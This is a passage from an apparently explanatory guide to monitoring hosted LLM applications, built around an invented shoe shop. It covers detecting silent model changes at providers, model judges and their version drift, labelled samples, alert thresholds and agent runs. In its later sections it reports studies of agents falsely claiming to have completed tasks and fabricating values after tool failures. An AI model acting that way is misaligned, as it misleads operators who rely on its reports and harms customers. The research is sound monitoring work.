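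Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

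No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two of those contacted did not reply. Nebius AI and one other provider declined to share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold probably missed smaller changes.

The main limitation is access. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from the GPT-4.1 models, which makes a one-token test impossible by that route.

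### Border inputs

The same group later achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply.

The softmax formula from the first section explains why a low temperature makes these prompts sensitive. If only two tokens matter and one's score exceeds the other's by d, its probability is

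p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

When two tokens' scores tie, each has a 50% chance of being chosen at any temperature. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises to only 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.9%, so a reply that used to vary between the two tokens is now almost always the same. With an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a whole point, a low temperature hides the change, because the leading token has a probability of practically 100% both before and after the update.

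Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation between batches produce enough of them in practice. To find them, the software sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that receive different replies. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. At each later check, it sends each prompt three times and computes the total variation distance between the old and new replies. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each reply.

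If a prompt used to get two replies equally often and now gets one of them three times in a row, the distance is 0.5. On an unchanged model this happens by chance a quarter of the time, so the method averages over several prompts. It would happen on all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On altered versions of nine open models, this method had an AUROC of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. Model equality testing had an AUROC of 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67.

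The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models. They tried 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they also counted endpoints that had to produce some reasoning first. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so the result may not hold for the most capable models. The method failed on two endpoints where the provider hid the reasoning, because the first token was not visible. It also requires control of the temperature, which some newer models don't allow.

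For live monitoring, they checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set of 93 daily for 23 days. Eight changed persistently. One change matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

### Stability Monitor and finite-choice questions

Border inputs belong to a particular model, so an operator may have to search for new ones after each change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every model. Every few hours it sends 800 requests, each only a few tokens long, and converts the replies to embeddings. For each prompt it computes the energy distance between the baseline replies X and the new replies Y:

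energy distance = 2 × average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖

The first term measures how far new replies are from old ones. The other two subtract the ordinary spread within each sample, so the result is close to zero if nothing has changed. The software adds up the distances over all prompts and runs a permutation test on the total.

A test repeated every four hours, with an alert whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, would raise about two false alarms a week on an unchanged model. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence from successive checks, using statistics designed for repeated testing. It records a change when the evidence passes a threshold, then uses the newest sample as the next baseline.

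In controlled tests with hourly checks, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantisation at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live endpoints serving Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025, it recorded a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable. In December, the monitor flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider.

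An even simpler test is to ask the model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Models pick some options more often than others, and which ones they pick most differs between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each, which cost $0.003 to $0.048 per check for the four models they priced. Across 16 models, including recent ones such as gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5, the test usually detected when one had replaced another, but for some models it also flagged a small change in configuration.

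### Whether the change matters

Logprob tracking flagged one change, on the provider Chutes, in which the decoded tokens differed but the probabilities stayed the same. The cause was probably a superficial edit to the software that converts between text and tokens. An engineer could spend an afternoon investigating such an alert and find nothing that affects customers.

The main objection to both fixed test prompts and baseline alerts is that they detect a change without showing whether it matters. The size of the change is only a rough guide to its importance. In Gao and colleagues' tests on programming tasks, the distance between two systems explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart but equally inaccurate, because they failed in different ways.

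The usual remedy is to add a small set of application questions with known answers. For the invented shop, one might be "Can I still return full-price boots that arrived 20 days ago?", to which the answer is yes. Other prompts can test behaviour that software can verify without judging the text. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes checking whether a reply has the required format, whether the model calls the right tool, and whether it refuses when it should. The shop could check that "Where is order 1041?" always leads to an order lookup.

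The set has to be large enough to show a meaningful decline. Suppose it has 100 questions and the assistant normally gets 4% wrong. If the error rate doubled, the shop would expect eight wrong answers instead of four, but if errors occur independently, about one normal day in 20 would also have eight or more. With 500 questions, it would expect 40 wrong answers instead of 20, and a normal day would practically never have 40 or more. Sending 500 questions a day adds 2.5% to the shop's traffic.

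If the questions are all easy, the assistant may still answer every one correctly after a moderate decline. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously in production. The shop could include questions that the assistant gets right only 80% or 90% of the time, such as those that combine an outlet purchase with a holiday extension.

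Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends checking the test itself in two steps. The first is running it twice on an unchanged model to see how much the results vary by chance. The second is introducing changes of known strength to see how small a change the test can detect. For the second step, the shop could run its questions on a copy of the assistant that uses a smaller model or lacks one help page.

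Kaplan's experiments show two ways a set of questions can miss a real change. When Kaplan trained two small open models on harmful medical advice, their answers shifted on particular kinds of question, which a single overall score would have hidden. The shop should therefore report results by topic. Reasoning could also hide the change. With reasoning off, one model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training advice grew, but with reasoning on they looked normal even when that share was three quarters. An operator should therefore run the questions at the reasoning setting customers get, and run them again before lowering it.

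Cost determines how often each test can run. Chauvin and colleagues report that one project ran a broad benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest using the inexpensive test to decide when to run a fuller one. The shop could send a short test prompt every hour and the 500 questions once a day, and again whenever the short test detects a change.

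### Combining test prompts with live traffic

Test prompts sent directly to the model can also help explain a deviation in live traffic. The table applies if the shop has compared live answers within each topic, so that a new mix of questions doesn't count as a change in the answers.

| | Live answers have not moved | Live answers have moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Test prompts have not moved** | Probably no recent change. Old errors may remain. | Probably a change in the application, its documents or the details of customers' questions. |
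| **Test prompts have moved** | Probably a change in the model or its serving that has little effect on this application. | Probably a change in the model or its serving that affects customers. |

Suppose replies about returns become shorter on Tuesday but the test prompts still give the same results. An engineer should look first at Tuesday's edits to the prompt and help pages. If the test results changed too, she should compare when each change began, because two unrelated changes can happen on the same day. A model change at noon can't explain replies that became shorter at nine that morning.

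If responses to the test prompts have changed but the live metrics have not, the shop should run its known-answer questions before dismissing the alert. Answers can get worse while live metrics such as length and refusals stay the same.

### Testing the model and the whole application

The shop can narrow the cause further by sending one set of test prompts directly to the model and another through the complete application, including its system prompt, document search and order lookup. If only the application's results change, the fault is probably in the shop's own software or documents. If both change, the model is the more likely cause.

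Anthropic found that the three changes behind the Claude Code incident of 2026 had not affected direct access to its models. Test prompts sent directly to the model would therefore not have revealed the changes, however often they ran. Programming tasks sent through Claude Code could have shown the effect of the lower reasoning effort and the length limit, given enough tasks to detect a small drop.

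The direct test should use the same model name, account, region and settings as the application. The test through the application needs a test customer whose orders never change, since otherwise an answer that is correct on Monday could be wrong on Friday. The shop should turn off response caching for these requests and leave them out of its statistics on live traffic. When it changes its return policy, it has to update the known answers the same day.

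The test should also run on the version that customers use. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will use the public build of Claude Code for the same reason.

### Faults that short test prompts miss

A short prompt in a new conversation cannot trigger a fault that depends on the conversation's history, such as the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. To catch one, the shop would need a scripted conversation that gives an order date, pauses for 70 minutes, and then asks several questions that depend on that date. Faults that occur only with long inputs require a test with a long conversation or a large document.

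Faults on a few servers are harder to catch, because the operator can't choose which server handles a request. In the 2025 routing fault, 0.8% of requests to one model initially went to the wrong servers. A test of 250 requests would have sent about two there, too few to change the overall distribution noticeably. Even during the worst hour, when the share reached 16%, only about 40 of the 250 would have gone to the wrong servers. Test requests that all come from one account or region may also never reach the faulty servers. The shop should send its test requests by the same routes as its customers' requests and start a new conversation each time, since follow-up messages tend to return to the same server.

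The time of day a test runs can also matter. Some faults, like one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, appear only at certain batch sizes, so a test that runs only at 4 a.m. could miss a fault that customers encounter at noon.

One-token tests also can't detect changes that appear only later in a response. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends them. The first token would stay the same, but a customer might not get the last two steps of the return instructions. The known-answer set should therefore include some questions that need long replies, with a check that the final step is there.

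## Setting thresholds and checking signals against labelled answers

Every signal so far produces a number, and somebody has to decide which values to flag. That decision requires answers labelled as right or wrong. Without labels, the invented shop can't tell whether flagged answers are usually wrong.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose the shop has a signal that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, which is better than most of the signals in the earlier sections. Of the day's 800 wrong answers it flags 640. But it also flags 1,920 of the 19,200 right ones, so the staff get 2,560 flags a day and only 25% of them are real. This percentage is the precision of the alert:

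precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of answers that are wrong, s is the share of wrong answers that the signal flags, and f is the share of right answers that it flags. If the assistant improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same signal raises 2,140 flags, of which 160 are real, and precision falls to about 7%. Precision falls because there are far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, while s and f are unchanged.

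A more typical signal does worse. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 in the 2024 tests. At that level, catching 80% of wrong answers would mean also flagging 38% of right ones, and only 8% of flagged answers would be wrong, even at the original error rate. For four in five flagged answers to be wrong, the signal could flag only about 0.8% of right answers.

Weak signals can still help people choose which answers to read and track the error rate. A person who reads 50 of the 2,560 flagged answers will find about 12 errors, compared with two in a random sample of 50. If wrong answers doubled to 8%, the number of flags would rise from 2,560 to about 3,120, while chance typically moves the daily count by only about 50. But the count would rise about as much if the signal began flagging 13% of right answers instead of 10%, so somebody has to read a sample before concluding that the assistant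 has become worse.

If the software handed every flagged conversation to staff, 1,920 customers a day would wait for a person even though the assistant had already answered them correctly. At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take staff 213 hours a day. The shop should therefore hand over a conversation only when the evidence of a problem is strong or a mistake would be very expensive.

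### Labels from people

The most direct source of labels is a reviewer who compares the reply with the shop's policy and the customer's order. Two reviewers will sometimes disagree, and simple agreement rates make this hard to see when nearly all answers are right. Suppose two people each mark 40 of 1,000 answers as wrong, but only 20 answers are on both lists. They agree on 96% of answers, although half of the errors that each one reports are missing from the other's list. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

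κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement here is 92.3%, so kappa is 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa can also understate agreement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, three annotators ranked the tested set-ups in the same order, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 because almost every rating was near the top of the scale. The shop should look at the disputed answers as well as the coefficient.

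Reviewers can also agree with one another while measuring the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model judge's scores with ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers still agreed with one another, as each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others. But their ratings depended on which article the summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it. The experts had also seen each other's first scores before their second round, and the study doesn't establish which group was right. The shop's reviewers might similarly all reward a friendly tone. Giving them a narrow written question, such as whether a customer who followed this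 reply would miss a deadline or pay the wrong amount, reduces that risk.

Customers' ratings also provide labels, but they are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. At that rate the shop would get 120 ratings a day, from customers who are unlikely to be typical. Software that judged the sentiment of the developers' next messages found a positive or negative reaction on about 8% of turns, and about seven in eight of these reactions were negative. People who checked a sample agreed with the software's labels 75% of the time.

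The larger problem is that user feedback measures satisfaction rather than correctness. A customer will be pleased to hear that she has 30 days even if that is wrong, and may click thumbs-down if correctly told that she has 14. Some feedback is also purely personal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model classed only 48% of critical feedback from real conversations as relevant to everybody who asks the same question. Finding feedback automatically is also unreliable. The better of two methods in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 69% of the feedback in one set of conversations and 36% in another.

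Later outcomes are stronger evidence. If the assistant tells a customer that she can still return her boots and the warehouse rejects the parcel, either the assistant or the warehouse made a mistake. But like complaints, these labels arrive late or not at all. A customer who wrongly hears that the deadline has passed will probably keep the boots, so the shop's records will show nothing unusual.

### Labels from model judges

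A model judge is a language model that scores another model's responses. It can label all 20,000 answers in a day, so operators often treat its scores as the truth. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, with human labels. On MT-Bench, where the task is to pick the response people prefer, the judges matched people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The percentages leave out ties, which probably explains part of the gap. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge that did well on one test could do badly on the other, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

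Results in specialised fields vary just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, 13 of which provided comparable rates of agreement between LLM judges and experts. These rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

For monitoring, the share of wrong answers the judge catches matters more than its overall agreement rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about incorrect student programs. Strong models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 4% of the shop's answers were wrong, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people on 93% of answers. But if wrong answers doubled to 8%, the share of answers it approved would fall only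 from 95.2% to 94.3%.

Adding more judges is of limited help. In *Beyond Consensus*, majority voting did not solve the problem. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer worked better, but each judge still missed most of the errors. Using a small set of human labels to estimate and correct the judges' bias halved the largest remaining error, to 1.2%.

Customer complaints can contain information that the judge lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback, then had a stronger model judge which revision was better. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault. For faults they had planted, the judge chose the fixed version 55% of the time for one revising model and 81% for the other. In real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less certain because the software that decided whether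 a fault was fixed agreed poorly with a human check. The shop should therefore have a person read an answer a customer disputes, even if the judge approved it.

### When the judge itself changes

A judge is usually a model behind a provider's API, so it can change in the same ways as the assistant. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay scoring. Some made the judge stricter and the others made it more lenient.

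In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was much worse, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone who read only the justifications would not have noticed the problem. They also found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on one set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one. With the standard deviation of 20 points from the earlier example, a shift of 0.45 would lower the shop's average judge score by nine points even though the assistant had not changed.

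Before replacing a judge, the shop can have both versions score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Zhang and Yang propose checking three things in order, which takes about 200 calls:

1. If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge barely separates good answers from bad ones, don't use it.
2. If the ranking of answers has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, score the old answers again or keep the old judge.
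3. If only the general level has moved, adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

They settled on the exact cut-offs after seeing some of their data, so the order of the checks is better supported than the numbers.

A provider may also change the judge without notice. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, which the current judge keeps rescoring alongside live traffic. A change in the assistant can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In simulations, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five live answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset, typically after about 500 live answers, and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 live answers, it detected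 the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

A judge that becomes stricter can also make the assistant look worse. Li therefore attributes the drop to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the live scores do, or within a set number of answers afterwards. Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter prompt and setting the limit at 300 answers. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

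### Correcting the judge with a small labelled sample

The shop doesn't need a perfect judge to estimate its accuracy. Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores for all answers with human labels for a few. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

corrected accuracy = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the labelled sample − human average on the labelled sample)

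Suppose the judge marks 97.0% of the day's 20,000 answers as correct, and people review a random 400 of the 20,000. On those 400, the judge marks 97.2% as correct and the reviewers mark 94.5% as correct, so the judge overestimates accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The corrected accuracy for the day is 97.0 − 2.7 = 94.3%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because it rests on only 400 labels. In this example, the judge rejected 11 of the 400 answers and people rejected 22. If people also rejected all 11 that the judge rejected, the margin of error is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±2.2 for the human labels alone. If they rejected only seven of those 11, the margin is ±2.1, so using the judge barely improves the estimate. Without any correction, the shop would have reported 97.0% with a margin of ±0.2, which is wrong by more than two points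 despite the narrow margin.

A refinement multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has little influence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this method and does not report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, because with very few labels the method can do worse than the labels alone. Fifteen is a bare minimum for the shop, since with 4% of answers wrong, a sample of 15 has a 54% chance of containing no wrong answers.

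The labelled answers must be a random sample of the traffic the estimate covers, not the suspicious answers chosen for review. Old labels are also risky, because the judge may be accurate on October's delivery questions but poor on December's questions about gift returns.

### Prediction-powered monitoring over time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this estimate to trigger an alarm. Their software tracks the average corrected error rate since monitoring began and calculates the lowest plausible value of the true average. It raises an alarm when that value exceeds the highest plausible baseline error rate plus a tolerance chosen by the operator.

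In the language model experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step, the prediction-powered monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 labelled only by another model. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions the small model could not answer. The true running error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 530.

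So the extra labels from a model cut the delay after the crossing from 250 steps to 220, or 12%. A better labelling model helped more. With the weight on its labels adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. The monitor kept its false alarms below the target, but the standard setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising one. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for a real one.

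An average since the start also reacts slowly to faults that appear late. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 4% of its answers wrong for 100 days and 8% from then on. The running average will take another 100 days to reach 6%. The shop should restart the average regularly, for example each month and after each release, although every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

### How many labels a comparison needs

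To compare accuracy in two periods, such as before and after a release, the shop can work out the number of labels in advance. By the usual convention, a test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If accuracy moves from p₁ to p₂, the number of labels in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracy falls from 96% to | Labels in each period | Reading time per period, at a minute each |
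|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,740 | 112 hours |
| 94% | 1,860 | 31 hours |
| 92% | 550 | 9 hours |
| 90% | 280 | 5 hours |

A team that labels 50 answers a week would need about 37 weeks of labels before a release and another 37 after it to detect a fall from 96% to 94%. It can still detect a very large drop, but it shouldn't describe smaller changes in its weekly figure as progress or decline.

A judge can reduce the number of labels needed if it makes different mistakes from the assistant. In the example with 400 labels, the judge that found 11 of the 22 errors would roughly halve that number, while the one that found seven and rejected four good answers would reduce it by only about a tenth. Another way to correct for a judge's mistakes is to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes an algorithm for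 choosing how many right and how many wrong answers to put in the labelled set, which can narrow the margin of error.

### Testing again and again

Checking many metrics every day increases the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tracks 50 metrics and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a normal day, it will get one every two days on average, and people soon stop reading alerts like that. Dividing the 1% among the metrics, so that each has a 0.02% chance, reduces this to one every 100 days, but a metric then has to move by about 3.7 standard deviations to trigger an alert, instead of 2.6.

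Testing one metric repeatedly causes the same problem, as it does with fixed test prompts. When Li reran a standard test with a 5% false-alarm limit on a rolling window after every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

Sequential tests avoid this by staying valid however often somebody looks. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the claim that 4% of answers are wrong, the shop can start with a score of 1. After each randomly chosen labelled answer, it multiplies the score by 2 if the answer is wrong and by 0.958 if it is right. These factors are 8/4 and 92/96, the error and success rates it wants to detect divided by the normal ones. If 4% of answers really are wrong, the average factor is exactly 1:

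0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can check the score after every answer and raise an alarm at 20. If 8% of answers are wrong from the start, reaching 20 takes about 200 labels on average.

The test is again slow to detect a late change. After 500 normal answers, the score has typically fallen to about 0.001, and if the error rate then doubled, it would take about 600 labels to raise the score to 20. Restarting the test each month limits this delay, but each restart carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. A cumulative-sum chart doesn't have this weakness, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes.

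Li's monitor uses betting tests and raised false alarms about the judge on 3% of unchanged streams. With the better detection settings, it cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. A cheaper version cost 21% as much but missed most of the declines in the assistant.

### From labelled answers to alerts

The shop first needs to know how its scores relate to errors on its own traffic. It can label 1,000 random answers, about 40 of which will be wrong, and calculate the share of errors at each score level. It should then check those error rates, and any threshold based on them, against a later week's labels, since a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

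If the aim is to limit false alarms, there is a simple rule. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of labelled right answers, k is the number of them that the threshold would flag, and ε is the permitted share of false alarms. With 378 right answers and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag two of them. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, provided that future traffic resembles the labelled sample. It says nothing about how many errors the monitor will catch, which depends on the signal. In one of their tests on mathematics, with about 30% false alarms allowed, a separate model that checked each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the lowest token probability caught about half.

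The threshold should depend on what mistakes and handovers cost. Suppose handing a conversation to a person costs the shop €3 and a wrong answer to an ordinary question costs it €10. Handing over is then worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. In the first example, only 25% of flagged answers are wrong, so handing them over isn't worthwhile. For a refund where a mistake would cost €150, the break-even point is 2%, so handing over flagged answers is well worthwhile. About 0.9% of unflagged answers are wrong, so these can usually be sent without involving a person, even for such refunds.

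Combining signals can raise precision a lot. If two signals each catch 80% of errors and flag 10% of right answers, and their mistakes are independent, counting only the answers that both flag leaves 512 real flags and 192 false ones, for a precision of 73%. Real signals often fail on the same answers. If the second signal flagged half of the right answers the first had flagged, there would be 960 false flags and precision could not exceed 40%. It is therefore better to combine different kinds of signals, such as a token probability and a conflict with another customer's answer, and to use logistic regression to learn their weights from the labels. By a common rule of thumb, 40 wrong answers are enough for about four signals.

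Each level of evidence then needs an action that somebody has agreed on beforehand:

| Action | Evidence | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One weak signal | A low token probability in a reply about shoe sizes |
| Review | A high rank among the day's suspicious answers, or more flags than usual in a slice | Flags on German warranty questions double |
| Abstain or hand over | An estimated chance of error above the break-even point | A 5% chance of error on a €150 refund |
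| Roll back | Human labels or known-answer questions confirm a decline that began with a release | Accuracy on returns falls from 96% to 90% after a prompt edit |

Before rolling anything back, an engineer should check the judge's anchors, because a stricter judge would produce the same chart. Xie also lists suspending a single feature, an option that falls between the last two rows. If only the refund answers have worsened, the shop can send refund questions to its staff and leave the rest of the assistant running.

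Thresholds stop being valid when the system changes. Xie recommends suspending old calibration guarantees after a confirmed change in behaviour and rebuilding them from new data. The shop should therefore label a fresh sample whenever it changes the model or prompt, and compare the old and new judges on the anchors whenever it changes the judge. Until the new labels are ready, it can rank answers by the signal and review the same number as before, since a ranking depends less on the exact scores than a fixed cut-off does. It should store each threshold with the versions of the model, prompt and judge that produced it, so that software can warn as soon as one of them changes.

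## Applications that act in many steps

An agent is an application in which a language model plans a task, calls tools to carry it out and reports when it has finished. Suppose the invented shop lets its assistant process returns as well as answer questions. A customer who bought a black pair of boots and a brown pair asks to return the brown pair. The agent looks up her orders, reads the return policy, creates a shipping label, issues a refund and emails her a confirmation. Every call returns a success code, but the agent has refunded the black pair instead of the brown one.

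Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a run a false success when the agent reports completing a task but the records show otherwise. The study covers 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent ended by falsely claiming completion, which amounts to about one in ten of all runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, this happened in only 3% of failed runs.

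### How errors accumulate over a run

If each step in a 20-step run is 99% reliable and errors are independent, 82% of runs (0.99²⁰) will be free of errors. Raising that to 96% would require each step to be 99.8% reliable.

Independence is a poor assumption, though. Suppose each run has 20 steps and 1% of all steps are wrong. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, 20% of runs contain one. But if the errors all come from runs in which the agent opens the wrong order at the start and bases every later step on it, only 1% of runs contain any. So with the same error rate per step, anywhere from 80% to 99% of runs could be free of errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that confidence can be well calibrated at every step and still provide little information about whether the whole run will succeed.

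Agents also recover from some errors during a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, the agent explicitly changed direction in 86.8% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

Agents recover less reliably when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and that 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. The fabrications arose when an agent accepted bad data on first seeing it. If each tool call fails 0.5% of the time, about 10% of 20-call runs include a failure. At these rates, roughly 0.6% to 2.5% of all such runs would end in a confident fabrication.

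In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. If the shop's order database times out and the lookup returns an empty list with a success code, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has no orders or the lookup failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut dishonest replies to about a tenth. It also gave operators a fixed phrase to search for in the traces.

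### Confidence at the step that chooses an action

An average over the run can hide one doubtful step, just as an average over an answer can hide one doubtful token. If the agent's confidence is 0.55 when it chooses which boots to refund and 0.99 at the other 19 steps, the average is 0.97. The shop should record the confidence at the refund call separately.

In the web-search tests, Li and colleagues asked the agents to state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated failed from successful runs with an average AUROC of 0.85, and no average over several steps did better. Halfway through the run, the AUROC was only about 0.60, and using the lowest confidence so far raised it to only 0.62. The agents' changes of direction help explain the weaker result at the halfway point, since low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little to do with its final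 answer. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the run ends and using the final confidence to decide whether to start again.

That works for research questions, where a wrong answer does no harm until somebody reads it. With a refund, the money has gone by the last step, so the shop needs a warning before the refund call. The evidence that confidence can provide one is weak. On airline tasks, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.485 for stated confidence and 0.205 for the probability of the generated text, which means the text of failed runs was usually more probable than that of successful ones. Until the shop has tested a signal on its own labelled returns, a fixed rule is safer, such as having a person approve every refund above €150.

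### Agreement on the final state

Repeated runs rarely take the same steps in the same order. One run may read the policy before looking up the order and another after, and both may issue the right refund. A monitor should therefore compare what each run changed: which item it refunded, how much it paid and which label it created. It has to ignore details that always differ, such as times and newly generated reference numbers. If four of five runs refund the brown boots and one refunds the black pair, the agreement is 0.8. The shop should also check which pair the live run refunded.

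Li and colleagues compared this kind of signal with stated confidence, using eight runs per question. For two models, the semantic entropy of the final answers had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. Stated confidence at the end of a single run had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.92 and did better in four of six comparisons. Both exceptions were on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Measuring agreement took eight runs instead of one and was usually less informative, although these tasks ended in an answer rather than a change to a database.

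The shop can't repeat a return five times on the live system, because the customer would receive five refunds. The shop needs a test copy of the database as it stood when the run began. Replaying the tool responses saved in the trace takes fewer resources, but it stops working when a new run makes a tool call that the original didn't.

### Baselines for a whole run

Xie argues that the unit to monitor should be the whole interaction, including tool outputs and feedback, and not a single response. For an agent, that means counting what happens over a run:

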